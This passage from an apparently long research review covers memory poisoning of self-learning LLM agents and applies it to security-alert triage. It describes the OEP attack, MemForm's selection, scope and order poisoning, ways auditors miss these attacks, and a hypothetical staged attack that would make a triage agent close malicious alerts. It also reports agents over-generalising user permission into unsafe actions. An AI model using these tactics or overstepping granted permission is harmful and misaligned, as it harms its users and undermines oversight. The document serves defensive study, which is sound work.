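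Wang and colleagues tested wrong advice separately, on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing coding agents. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills on the same topic, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Qwen solved 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. It solved only about one task fewer with incorrect skills than with none, so most of the gap between correct and incorrect skills came from the help the correct ones gave. Wrong lessons may do more harm in triage, because a lesson that an alert is benign can lead an agent to end an investigation that would have found the attack.

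A write gate, in which GPT-5.5 assessed each new skill before the agent stored it, helped one agent but not another. With this gate, the lessons-only agent's success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved skills to the agent with temporary lessons, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They had no figures for variation between runs in this test or the AppWorld one, so the results of both tests are suggestive at best.

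The main difficulty for triage is that the agent in these simulations received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, so it could take patterns only from real successes and warnings only from real failures. In a SOC, a wrongly closed alert looks like a success. An agent that retrieved it could write "PowerShell from this admin tool is benign" as temporary advice, which would be just as broad as a stored rule but would apply to only one alert before disappearing. The agent could write it again only if it retrieved the false case again, so alerts that don't resemble that case would be safer than they are with a stored lesson.

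### Why deleting a lesson may not remove the error

If an analyst deletes the false PowerShell lesson, the closures it led to stay in case memory. The agent may also have written other lessons from those closures, perhaps one about the tool's service account and another about scripts that run at night. These descendants of the deleted lesson stay too.

Wang and colleagues call the process that creates such descendants "error reproduction". A lesson shapes an action, the agent records the action, and reflection on the record produces a new lesson with the same error. Unlike reuse of the old lesson, this puts the error in a separate item with its own wording. Wang and colleagues show that deleting only the parent leaves every stored descendant and every record unchanged, which follows from what deletion does and needs no experiment. Someone can still delete the descendants too, if they can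 find them.

The researchers then break a single reflection into three probabilities. They label a lesson faulty according to some fixed test, and define:

- Exposure, *q*: the chance that the records chosen for reflection include at least one that the agent made with a faulty lesson in its instructions.
- Regeneration, α: the chance that reflection produces a faulty lesson, given exposed records.
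- Admission, η: the chance that the agent stores that faulty lesson, given that it came from exposed records.

The chance that the records are exposed and the new lesson is faulty is *q* × α, by the definition of conditional probability. Multiplying by η gives the chance that all three things happen. Reflection can also produce faulty lessons from records with no such exposure, so the total can only be larger:

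Pr(the agent writes and stores a faulty lesson) ≥ *q* × α × η

The three events don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier ones as given.

A hypothetical triage agent with *q* = 0.3, α = 0.4 and η = 0.5 has at least a 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% chance of storing a faulty lesson from exposed records each time it reflects. Over 50 reflections, the chance of storing at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The 95% figure assumes that the reflections are independent and that *q*, α and η stay constant, which Wang and colleagues don't claim. In practice, each new faulty lesson could expose more records and raise *q*, while a clean-up would lower it.

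Under the same assumptions, a stricter write gate that admits only one in ten of these lessons lowers the chance to 1.2% per reflection, but it is still about 45% over 50 reflections. Keeping all exposed records out of reflection would reduce *q* to zero, but the agent can do this only if it recorded which lessons were in its instructions during each investigation.

The temporary-lesson design stores no lessons, so η has no role in it, but errors can still feed back through stored cases. Wrong advice can lead to a wrong verdict, and the agent keeps the case. When it later writes advice from that case, the error may return.

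A high α also doesn't show that old lessons cause new ones to be faulty. If reflection produces faulty lessons 40% of the time whether or not the records are exposed, removing the parent lesson won't help. It is more useful to compare α with the rate of faulty lessons from unexposed records, which Wang and colleagues attempted using the logs from their experiments.

The researchers flagged a lesson as faulty if the agent's success rate on test tasks was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it didn't. Lessons with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other lessons in most of six combinations of model and environment. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, with Llama on household tasks.

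This is consistent with error reproduction but is weak evidence for it. An agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, so the lessons look harmful even if the difficulty of the tasks caused the failures. Records of those tasks would then produce lessons that the agent again retrieves on hard tasks, and both parent and descendant would be flagged even though no error passed between them. A lesson counts as a "parent" if it was in the agent's instructions when the agent made the record, whether or not the agent followed it.

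The flag can be noisy, because three test tasks were enough to assign one. Suppose a lesson has no effect on an agent that succeeds half the time. If the agent retrieved the lesson on exactly three tasks, there would be a 50% chance that it succeeded on one or none of them, and the lesson would be flagged. Wang and colleagues don't have the number of lessons in each group, and they didn't recheck the totals against the underlying logs. They say the result is an association and can't establish a causal effect.

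### Faults that nobody planted

Reading the lessons is a more direct way to find out how they go wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ExpeL, did this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* for three systems that write lessons in different forms. The agents started with no memory and learned only from failed attempts, without being told that the attempts had failed. Three annotators then compared each update with the attempt behind it. The table gives the range across 11 combinations of model, system and environment. One update can have several faults.

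| Fault | Example | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a mistake as good practice | The agent uses up its steps on an exhaustive search, then recommends exhaustive searches | 20–44% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | It takes filters on the wrong category page as proof that it has found the right page | 25–53% |
| Dropping a condition or overstating certainty | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page" | 20–35% |
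| Turning a bad judgment into a harmful instruction | It decides to hand over a customer after three failed explanations, although repairs remain | 23–43% |

The third row shows over-generalisation without an attacker. The original warning about going back was correct, and the reflection included the condition under which it applied, but the stored version left that condition out. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models whose updates the annotators read, between 20% and 26% of updates had this fault.

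These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that each model had already failed three times. But a triage agent would also have to judge from its own records whether a search that found nothing was thorough or badly aimed.

Zhao and colleagues also traced how the agent used its rule about handing over customers in later tasks. The rule came from one failed attempt to fix a simulated customer's phone. In a later conversation, the agent had just decided to guide the customer through switching on data roaming when it recalled the rule and transferred the case instead. In another, the agent had told the customer to look for a menu item called "run_speed_test", which was the internal name of a diagnostic. When the customer couldn't find it, the agent took the confusion as grounds for applying the rule. Both tasks failed with repairs left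 undone. The researchers didn't rerun them without the rule, so the tasks might have failed anyway. A triage lesson that says to close an alert after three empty searches could do similar damage, because an agent that searches badly would meet the condition more easily.

Removing false lessons wasn't enough to make memory useful. When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified as correct, the agents did slightly better on the tasks the lessons came from. In four of five tests on new tasks, they ended up doing no better than agents without lessons, because the correct lessons were too closely tied to their original tasks. Learning from successful attempts helped the agents more on new tasks than being told how they had failed.

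A successful attempt can also produce a bad lesson. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. One task asked for code repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". An early version of the system could see that answer when it wrote its lesson, which advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved the lesson for three later tasks, all of which had matching repositories, but it returned "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each task.

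The researchers then hid the answer from the part of the system that writes lessons and excluded attempts that had succeeded by luck. The new lesson explained how to list the repositories, sort them by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. Because the researchers made both changes together, they can't tell which one mattered.

Of 7,937 WebArena attempts that the official checker accepted, a language model judged 412 (about 5%) to be lucky successes, meaning they were correct for the wrong reason. Of these, 345 gave no final answer. Two people reviewed a sample and agreed with 86 of the 94 flags on which they could reach a clear decision.

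It is especially easy to be right by luck in triage because attacks are rare. If an agent closed every alert without looking, a check of verdicts alone would approve nearly all of those cases as sources for lessons, even though none contains a real investigation. A case with a correct verdict can therefore still teach the agent to stop looking too early.

### What happens as lessons accumulate

Song and colleagues also tracked how memory systems performed over a long series of coding tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. At intervals, they tested each agent on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks it had never seen. Two earlier systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, kept adding lessons. Both improved at first, then declined, and eventually did worse than an agent with no memory. They fell below that level sooner on the unseen tasks.

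After 400 tasks, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 lessons and ReasoningBank held 665. Hippo, which removes duplicates and replaces lessons that conflict, held 83. Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than either other system on each set. A version of Hippo that only added lessons solved 72% and 66%.

Song and colleagues suggest that the decline may occur because new lessons crowd out useful old ones or because the agent keeps retrieving false ones. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so the decline doesn't measure how errors spread. Adding more entries doesn't seem to be harmful in itself, at least when the entries are cases. The driving agent in the study by Xiong and colleagues kept improving as its store grew to more than 1,000 cases, provided it stored only accurate plans.

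How Hippo wrote its lessons mattered more than how it tidied them. It makes eight attempts at each task and compares them before writing any lessons. On WebArena, an agent without memory succeeded 64.2% of the time. When Hippo summarised each attempt separately and stored all the summaries, success was 61.3%, lower than with no memory. When it compared the attempts first, success rose to 70.1%, and to 72.9% when it could also delete and replace old lessons. Letting the model repeatedly rewrite existing lessons lowered success to 54.6%. These versions may also have differed in the number and length of their lessons, which could explain some of the differences in success.

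A triage agent could borrow this method by investigating the same alert eight times, as long as the logs were still available. Comparing the results might reveal that some runs had searched in the wrong place. The comparison would help less if the logs lacked evidence of the attack, or if an attacker had staged convincing evidence of maintenance, because all eight investigations could then reach the same wrong verdict. On WebArena, Hippo's judge had access to the correct answer, which a SOC wouldn't have.

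Even so, one of Hippo's rules would limit the damage. When all eight attempts succeed and the judge accepts their reasoning, Hippo writes no lesson. Eight matching but mistaken dismissals would look like eight successes, so Hippo wouldn't write a general lesson from the false case. But it also wouldn't write one after eight correct dismissals of a routine maintenance job, so the agent would have to investigate the job again next time.

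## Correct but unusual cases that become general rules

The bad lessons in those experiments arose by accident, but Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) produced such lessons on purpose in *OEP*. (This is a different team from the one that compared the four memory designs.) OEP stands for Obsessive Experience Poisoning, an attack in which a user gives an agent unusual cases, and the agent reflects on them and turns them into a harmful general rule.

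### How the attack works

The attacker is an ordinary user who can talk to the agent but can't change its instructions, tools, underlying model or stored memory. The agent later reflects on the conversation as it would on any other. The attack can harm others only if the agent shares its lessons across sessions, which Wang and colleagues assume it does.

In each case, the attacker describes an unusual task and a solution that is correct for that task but would fail on most ordinary ones. The attacker also warns of terrible consequences for anyone who doesn't use that solution. The attacker never states the general rule, so a filter looking for malicious instructions finds none. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats OEP separately from attacks that plant triggers in memory, because the harm comes from applying an experience outside the situation where it was useful.

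An agent could draw many different lessons from a single odd success, most of them harmless. Wang and colleagues use a simple model of how the agent chooses among them. Each candidate lesson has a score, and the agent's chance of writing that lesson is proportional to *e* raised to the score. The score rises with support from the cases in the batch, the severity of the harm the lesson seems to prevent, and trust in the lesson's source. It falls with complexity, which favours lessons with few scope conditions.

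Suppose 20 lessons fit the case equally well. The agent then has a 5% chance of picking the one the attacker wants. If a frightening consequence adds 4 to that lesson's score, the chance rises to *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 19), or about 74%. These numbers are invented, and Wang and colleagues offer the model as an abstraction, not as proof of how agents reason.

They also expect the agent to give the resulting rule a high priority, in proportion to the harm it supposedly prevents. They argue that agents examine a user's instructions more closely than rules the agents wrote themselves. If so, an agent will examine an attacker's idea less closely once reflection has turned it into one of the agent's own rules.

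### The damage in three kinds of task

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 350 school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that called for software tools, such as booking a flight. For each kind of task, they submitted ten cases before the agent reflected, then tested it afterwards. AI models drafted the cases, and people supervised the revisions.

They used three agents. The first was a simple agent, and the second had a memory built with LangChain, a software library for agents. Both ran on GPT-4o, an older model. The third was OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which ran on the newer GPT-5.4. Each cell below gives the result with no memory, then with ordinary learning, then after the attack.

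| Agent | Maths accuracy | Medical accuracy | Steps per tool request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 82.57% / 91.43% / 40.29% | 84.29% / 87.14% / 42.86% | 1.11 / 1.18 / 2.87 |
| LangChain, GPT-4o | 90.57% / 92.86% / 38.57% | 83.71% / 85.71% / 44.86% | 1.14 / 1.16 / 2.83 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 96.00% / 98.86% / 28.57% | 91.71% / 93.14% / 69.43% | 1.16 / 1.31 / 3.08 |

On maths and medicine, every attacked agent did much worse than the same agent with no memory. On tool requests, the attack was meant to waste money and time, and the agents took more than twice as many steps. They still completed most requests correctly, though the simple agent's accuracy fell from 98.25% to 86.84%.

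The comparison with ordinary learning may not be entirely fair, because in the published prompts the agent with ordinary learning gets examples of successful solutions, while the attacked agent gets a lesson written from incident records. Losing useful examples could explain some of the 51-point fall, but not all of it, since the simple agent lost only 9 points on maths when it had no memory.

The reflection instructions probably made the attack easier. They told the model to act as a safety analyst, find out why errors had occurred, and write down the most important operational principle for avoiding similar failures. A model given those instructions is likely to write a broad, cautious rule even without an attacker.

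The published examples also don't fit the description "locally correct" well. For each kind of task, eight of the ten cases showed a standard or inferior method leading to a bad outcome, and only two showed the unusual solution succeeding. One of the medical cases records a wrong diagnosis and then describes the harm it would do. In the travel cases, the agent books in the usual way and extreme weather ruins the trip.

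The agent learned from the travel stories to check the forecast before every travel booking, even for an indoor business meeting. From the medical stories, it learned to favour whichever diagnosis had the worst possible consequences. It then chose dengue fever over chikungunya for a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, because dengue is more often fatal. So the experiment mainly shows how agents learn from alarming stories of failure, and is weaker evidence about how they learn from unusual cases that are simply true.

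### The role of the claimed consequence

Wang and colleagues measure the attack's success in two ways. The experience success rate (ESR) is the share of the agent's written lessons that contain the intended harmful rule, as judged by another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all test questions on which the attack made the agent's behaviour worse. In maths and medicine, that means a wrong answer the agent wouldn't have given without the attack. In tool use, it means extra steps, even if the agent completes the request.

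The researchers then removed parts of the cases to see which ones mattered. All the figures below are for GPT-4o.

| What the cases contained | Maths ESR | Maths ASR | Medical ASR | Tool-use ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 12.29% | 8.86% | 5.26% | 7.02% |
| Task and solution | 19.43% | 14.57% | 10.29% | 17.54% |
| Task, solution and claimed consequence | 77.43% | 59.14% | 52.00% | 71.93% |

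When the model saw the unusual task and its solution without the claimed consequence, it usually didn't write the rule the attacker wanted. This is strong evidence that not every unusual case in an agent's memory becomes a general rule.

The consequence seems to matter mainly when the agent writes the lesson. On maths, adding the consequence made the harmful rule about four times as likely as with the task and solution alone. But ASR divided by ESR was about 75% without the consequence and 76% with it. If all the failures came from harmful rules, the agent was about equally likely to follow such a rule either way, which doesn't fit well with the claim that a severe consequence gives the rule a higher priority. In tool use, the ratio rose somewhat, from 80% to 85%.

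An ESR of 77% also can't describe a single shared memory, which either contains the rule or doesn't. The percentages match whole numbers of test questions, which suggests that the agent wrote a separate lesson for each question. An agent with one shared store would have less even results. It might avoid the harmful rule altogether, or write it once and then fail on most later questions.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of OEP on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it did much worse. Its attack success rate ranged from 0% to 20.52% across two systems that turn experience into skills, each tested on three tasks: judging whether one sentence implies another, spotting paraphrases and writing code.

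This isn't a clean replication, because their version could use only verified successes, whereas most of the original cases were failures. Their ASR was also stricter, counting a wrong answer only if the agent had visibly applied the target behaviour. The result still shows that OEP's high success rates depend on the kind of experience an agent is allowed to learn from.

Their own attack provides separate evidence that a stated consequence matters. Each of its cases explains how the output would have changed without the target behaviour. When the researchers removed that explanation from the sentence task, the attack success rate fell from 73.68% to 1.03% with one system and from 71.05% to 34.02% with the other. The explanations described a changed answer, not a disaster, so a stated consequence may not work through fear. It could work by identifying which of many details caused the success.

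### How far reflection widens the error

Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that saw the attack cases directly and wrote no lessons from them. Its ASR was 47.14% on maths, 34.29% on medicine and 64.91% on tool use, compared with 59.14%, 52.00% and 71.93% for the agent that wrote lessons. Writing lessons therefore increased the ASR by about a quarter on maths, a half on medicine and a tenth on tool use.

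Those increases are modest compared with the 300-fold growth in reach in the earlier PowerShell example, but the two figures measure different things. In this test, the cases evidently influenced the agent on a large share of ordinary questions, even without a lesson. An agent that retrieved only cases resembling the new task would retrieve these cases much less often, so the gap between the effects of cases and lessons would probably be wider.

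### Ordinary cases in the same batch

Wang and colleagues tested whether normal cases would dilute the attack. They mixed attack cases with normal ones, where the unusual method didn't apply, and had the agent reflect on the whole batch. The attack had little effect when attack cases were a small part of the batch. As their share grew, ESR and ASR rose faster than the share did, and both peaked when the batch contained only attack cases.

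In their model, one reason is that a method's apparent success rate is an average over the cases in the batch. If the method works on every attack case but on only 10% of normal ones, it appears to work 100% of the time in a batch of attack cases, 55% of the time in an even mixture, and 19% of the time when one case in ten is an attack. The last figure is close to the true rate, so that batch gives much less support for writing the rule.

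This also suggests that one odd case is not enough. A single attack case in a batch of ten is at the low end of the range, where the attack barely worked. The large drops in accuracy seem to come from batches with no ordinary cases.

But the protection depends on batch size. An agent that reflects after every investigation has a batch of one, so when a case is false, it is the only evidence the agent considers. Wang and colleagues didn't test one attack case alone. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* describes a different kind of system, a security defence, which wrote an over-broad rule after a single successful attack.

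Waiting for several cases to agree before using a rule can make an agent adapt poorly when conditions change. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents learned trading rules with no attacker present. One memory design used rules drawn from single episodes, and another activated a rule only after several episodes supported it. The single-episode design did worse on new tasks, scoring 0.460 below an agent that learned nothing, compared with 0.036 below for the multi-episode design. But when the market changed and the old rule stopped working, the single-episode design improved by 0.716 after two new episodes, while the multi-episode design fell by 0.180.

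Similarly, if a triage agent requires several supporting cases before it adopts a rule, one false case will do less damage, but the agent will be slower to learn that a tool it used to trust has become dangerous.

### How long the rule lasts

The harmful rule didn't fade quickly. After 50 more ordinary queries, the attack success rate on tool use was still 72%, almost the same as at the start. An anonymous set of reading notes, 科研空间's *OEP* (2026), gives 56% for maths and 48% for medicine at the same point, which would be drops of only 3 or 4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the rule's persistence to the priority it gets from its claimed consequence.

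A simpler explanation is that ordinary queries gave the agent little evidence against the rule, because a needless weather check doesn't make a booking fail. Likewise, an agent could repeatedly apply a rule that wrongly closes alerts without seeing evidence that the rule is wrong. But 50 queries is a short test for triage, since a queue that receives 10,000 alerts a day gets 50 in about seven minutes.

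### Why an auditor misses it

Wang and colleagues compared OEP with four other attacks on the maths task, against two defences: a filter for explicitly malicious user messages, and a language model that audited both user messages and memories for malicious instructions, hidden triggers and faulty reasoning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | No defence | Message filter | Auditor |
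|---|---|---|---|
| OEP | 59.14% | 58.57% | 40.29% |
| MINJA | 68.86% | 65.43% | 14.86% |
| MemoryGraft | 52.57% | 50.57% | 5.43% |
| AgentPoison | 46.29% | 48.86% | 5.71% |
| InjectAgent | 97.71% | 3.43% | 3.71% |

The filter stopped InjectAgent, which gives the agent direct instructions, but did almost nothing against the other attacks. The auditor stopped most of the attacks that depend on bad instructions, triggers or false claims, but reduced OEP by less than a third.

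Wang and colleagues conclude that checks for malicious content don't reveal whether a lesson transfers to other tasks. Yet they had instructed their auditor to reject rules drawn from special cases but stated as general principles. This helped, but the harmful rule still appeared in 47.43% of lessons, down from 77.43%.

The error is hard to catch partly because it lies in the step from the case to the rule. An auditor that reads the case and the rule separately may find nothing wrong with either. For example, checking the forecast before a trip sounds like good advice. To see that the rule goes too far, the auditor needs ordinary cases in which it would be wasteful or wrong. The claimed consequence is also hypothetical, so there may be no record to check it against.

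Two other defences did better. Searching for a broader range of cases before storing a rule reduced ASR to 37.43% on maths, 27.43% on medicine and 46.49% on tool use. Having several agents question and debate the proposed rule reduced it further, to 28.86%, 21.43% and 30.70% respectively, but the attack still lowered maths accuracy by 25 points. Wang and colleagues don't say how many useful lessons either defence rejected.

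To apply the broader search to triage, the agent could look for past attacks that used an admin tool before storing a rule that PowerShell from that tool is benign. Debate might be less useful against staged activity, for the same reason that investigating an alert eight times might be.

### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

Wang and colleagues claim that more capable models are more vulnerable to OEP because they follow instructions better and give more weight to warnings. Their comparison of five models offers only limited support for this. On GPT-4o-mini, the smallest, the attack success rate was about 30% for all three kinds of task. On GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max, it ranged from 53% to 60% on maths, 44% to 53% on medicine and 67% to 73% on tool use.

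Only GPT-4o-mini differs clearly from the other models. Among the other four, newer models don't appear to be more vulnerable. DeepSeek-V3.2 is much newer than GPT-4o, but the attack worked on it less often in all three kinds of task. The results are consistent with a model needing some minimum ability to write the intended rule and then follow it, but they don't show that vulnerability keeps rising with ability above that minimum.

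The GPT-5.4 results are also inconclusive. The model lost more accuracy on maths than GPT-4o did but less on medicine, and it ran on a different agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw has stricter safeguards for health questions, but they didn't test this. In the earlier comparison of four memory designs, adding lessons to stored cases harmed the weakest model most, so greater ability can also protect an agent from bad lessons.

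### A staged investigation that ends in "benign"

None of these experiments involved alert triage, but the same idea could work there without any false verdict. An attacker with access to the admin tool could use it to run harmless scripts and let the agent investigate them. The agent would correctly close each alert as benign and record only true evidence, so a later check of those verdicts would find nothing wrong. But if the agent learned from these cases that PowerShell from the tool is benign, the attacker could then run a malicious script the same way, and the agent could apply the rule and close that alert too.

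The claimed consequence would be harder to reproduce in triage, where the agent writes the record and the attacker controls only the activity and a few text fields, whereas in OEP the attacker writes the whole case. OEP's warnings also push agents towards caution, as *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* points out. In triage, that would cause needless escalations rather than missed attacks.

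To get a permissive rule, the attacker would have to make escalation look harmful, for example by suggesting that it had delayed an urgent repair. It is unknown whether this would work. If the attacker can't plant such a claim, the closest evidence is the ASR of roughly 5% to 18% that OEP achieved without one, though that result came from ten cases about other kinds of task.

Ordinary cases may not offer the same protection here either. In the mixing experiment, they gave the model a reason to doubt the unusual method, but genuine maintenance jobs could support the broad rule, as in the batch of 20 described earlier.

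How the agent chooses its batches would matter too. Suppose the attacker stages 30 of the 600 monthly PowerShell launches. A random batch of ten would usually contain one of them or none. But if the agent groups cases by account before reflecting, the attacker's account could fill a whole batch. The agent might then write a lesson that applies only to that account, which would look suitably narrow but still cover the attacker's next script.

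## How selection, scope and order change the lesson

An attacker who fills a batch with harmless jobs changes what an agent learns without falsifying any records. The cases an agent keeps, the situations they cover and the order in which it reads them can all affect the lesson. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested these effects separately, alongside attacks that use false records. None of its scenarios involves alert triage, though several involve running computer systems.

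### Clean and poisoned histories

In one scenario, a new software release fails its health check. The operator should restart the service if it is a trial release that no live customers use, and otherwise go back to the previous release. A good lesson covers both cases, while a bad one has the operator restart the service whenever a health check fails.

Each test compares a clean condition with a poisoned one. The agent gets a lesson of at most 120 words and answers a question without seeing the cases behind the lesson. The two conditions differ in one of five ways:

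- Content. The attacker writes the bad lesson directly into memory. In the other four tests, the model writes the lesson itself.
- Evidence. Both histories usually have four cases, but three of those in the poisoned history are fabrications.
- Scope. Both histories usually have six genuine cases, but the poisoned set makes an action look suitable in more situations than it is.
- Selection. The agent keeps four of the same nine genuine cases, but mostly different ones.
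- Order. The agent reads the same six genuine cases in a different order.

A question is eligible only if the agent answers it correctly both with no lesson and with the clean lesson. The attack success rate is the share of eligible questions on which the poisoned lesson makes the agent choose the attacker's action. Suppose a triage agent correctly escalates 90 of 100 attack alerts with no lesson, and 85 of those 90 with the clean lesson, so 85 alerts are eligible. If the poisoned lesson makes it close 51 of those 85, the attack success rate is 51/85, or 60%.

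The rate therefore measures damage to previously correct behaviour, not how common such attacks are or how hard they would be to carry out. The eligibility rule also excludes questions that the agent can answer only with the help of memory, such as whether a script belongs to the company's own IT staff. A false lesson might do more damage on those alerts, because the agent has less evidence to contradict it.

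Pan and colleagues tested six models from 2026 in two formats, multiple choice and free-form answers. With clean lessons, every model got fewer than 4% of questions wrong. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order | Average | Free-form average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% | 35.2% | 49.0% |
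| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% | 84.0% | 87.1% |

The free-form rates look higher partly because only 68% of free-form questions were eligible on average, compared with 96% of multiple-choice questions. As a share of all free-form questions, the averages range from 33.5% to 60.7%.

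Genuine cases sometimes did more damage than a planted rule. Claude followed the attacker's rule on 20.4% of questions when the attacker wrote it directly into memory, but took the attacker's action on 52.4% when Claude wrote its own lesson from a biased selection of genuine cases. A lesson written from cases may sound more persuasive than a bare rule, and the two tests used partly different questions. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Claude trusts its own work more, since the prompt labels both texts simply as memory. Gemini followed the planted rule slightly more often than the lesson from selected cases.

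### Scope: a rule that works where it was learned

In the scope test, the clean history includes cases where a different action was right. The poisoned history omits those cases, emphasizes the benefits of the attacker's preferred action, and adds cases where that action happened to work outside its proper scope. Like OEP's frightening stories, these added cases do more than show a narrow success, so we can't tell from this test what a model would conclude from narrow successes alone.

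After learning from the poisoned history, DeepSeek acted correctly on 99.4% of questions within the original scope but only 26.7% of those outside it. Claude's figures were 100.0% and 52.0%. High accuracy within the original scope is no evidence that an agent learned a good lesson, because the attacker's action is correct there and an agent that always took it would score 100%.

In the invented triage example, a careful lesson and a broad one lead to the same verdicts on maintenance jobs with signed scripts and approved change requests. An analyst who tests the broad lesson on more such jobs will find no mistakes. To expose the problem, the analyst has to test it on a job with an unsigned script or no change request.

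An agent can also apply a narrowly worded lesson too widely. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied this without an attacker. Users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents later faced high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Of 599 notes the agents wrote about the chores, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given.

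Liang and colleagues gave some agents the original conversation instead of their own notes, to separate the effect of the note from that of the experience. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never took unsafe actions. With the conversation, they did so in 10% to 60% of episodes, depending on the model and the kind of task, and with their own notes in 35% to 81%. Writing the note therefore led to more unsafe actions in most settings, but the agents also over-generalised from an exact record. How broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. Still, *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that narrower wording repaired some harmful lessons.

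### Selection: genuine cases with the contrast removed

For the selection test, Pan and colleagues also had the models write lessons from the full pool of cases. On the same questions, this raised DeepSeek's share of correct actions from 28.8% to 96.2%, and Claude's from 47.6% to 93.7%. The full pool had more than twice as many cases, so this comparison alone can't show whether the choice of cases or their number mattered. But four well-chosen cases were enough, since the clean selection had only four and, by the eligibility rule, led to the right answer on all of these questions.

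A triage agent with limited memory might keep only its most recent cases. In a hypothetical example, an agent has investigated PowerShell from the admin tool nine times, catching three attacks, but can store only four cases. An attacker then runs a few harmless scripts, which the agent correctly closes as benign. If these cases push the three attacks out of memory, the agent will draw its next lesson only from benign cases.

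Pan and colleagues tested whether timing alone could cause this. They had an agent keep only its most recent successful cases, then varied when each case finished. This reproduced both the clean and the poisoned selections in all 144 tests. But the attacker controlled the timing completely, and no unrelated events interfered. In a queue with 600 PowerShell launches a month, other cases could soon displace the attacker's, unless the agent kept a separate short history for each account.

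### Order: the last case and the update rule

In the order test, the agent revises its lesson after every case. Three cases support the right action and three support the one the attacker wants, and all six ended well. The clean order ends with the three cases for the right action, and the poisoned order ends with the other three.

On questions that the agents answered correctly after the clean order, DeepSeek chose the right action 42.1% of the time with the poisoned order and 77.5% with random orders. Claude did so 62.4% and 83.5% of the time. Random orders therefore also caused some errors, though fewer than the poisoned order.

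In an invented example, an agent triages six harmless alerts from a remote-support tool. It closes three after checking for an approved support request and the other three without checking. All six verdicts are correct, but only the check would catch an intruder using the tool. If the three unchecked cases come last, the agent may learn to skip the check.

The instructions in this test required the model to keep a single preference and not to invent scope conditions that would reconcile conflicting cases. Such conditions would have had no support, because all six cases came from the same situation. A triage agent without these restrictions might record both practices and the circumstances for each, but it might also treat an accidental difference between the cases as meaningful.

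The last case accounted for much of the effect. Pan and colleagues fixed which case came last and shuffled the rest. The agent chose the attacker's action on 9.4% of questions when the last case supported the right action, and on 65.8% when it supported the attacker's. With the original poisoned order, the agent chose the attacker's action on 58.3% of the same questions, so carefully arranging the earlier cases gave no advantage. Their order still mattered somewhat, since reshuffling them with an attacker-supporting case fixed at the end changed the outcome on 55.6% of questions.

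These rates are hard to reconcile with the results for random orders. If half of random orders end with each kind of case, the agent should choose the attacker's action on about 38% of questions. But under random orders, DeepSeek went wrong on only 22.5% and Claude on 16.5%. Pan and colleagues may have put unusually influential cases last, so a typical last case could have a smaller effect.

The rule the agent used to update its lesson changed the outcome even more. The table shows the attack success rate for four update rules, each tested on the same cases in the same poisoned order.

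| Update rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the smallest justified change to the current lesson | 53.7% | 33.5% |
| Rewrite the lesson after each case, using all cases so far | 52.3% | 14.2% |
| Give newer cases more weight | 99.3% | 58.0% |
| Read the whole sequence together | 0.0% | 1.7% |

On DeepSeek, giving recent cases more weight let the attacker's last three cases control the lesson almost completely. This weighting is appealing in triage because companies keep changing their software and staff. Reading all the cases together nearly removed the attacker's control, but Pan and colleagues tested this on histories of about six cases, which easily fit in one prompt. A triage agent with thousands of cases would have to summarise or sample them first, which would bring back the problem of selection.

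Repeated revision can also harm a lesson when there is no attacker. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. When it read all the solutions in one update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) found that ExpeL's results on programming problems also depended on the order of its training tasks. A controller that accepted only some of the proposed updates reduced this variation.

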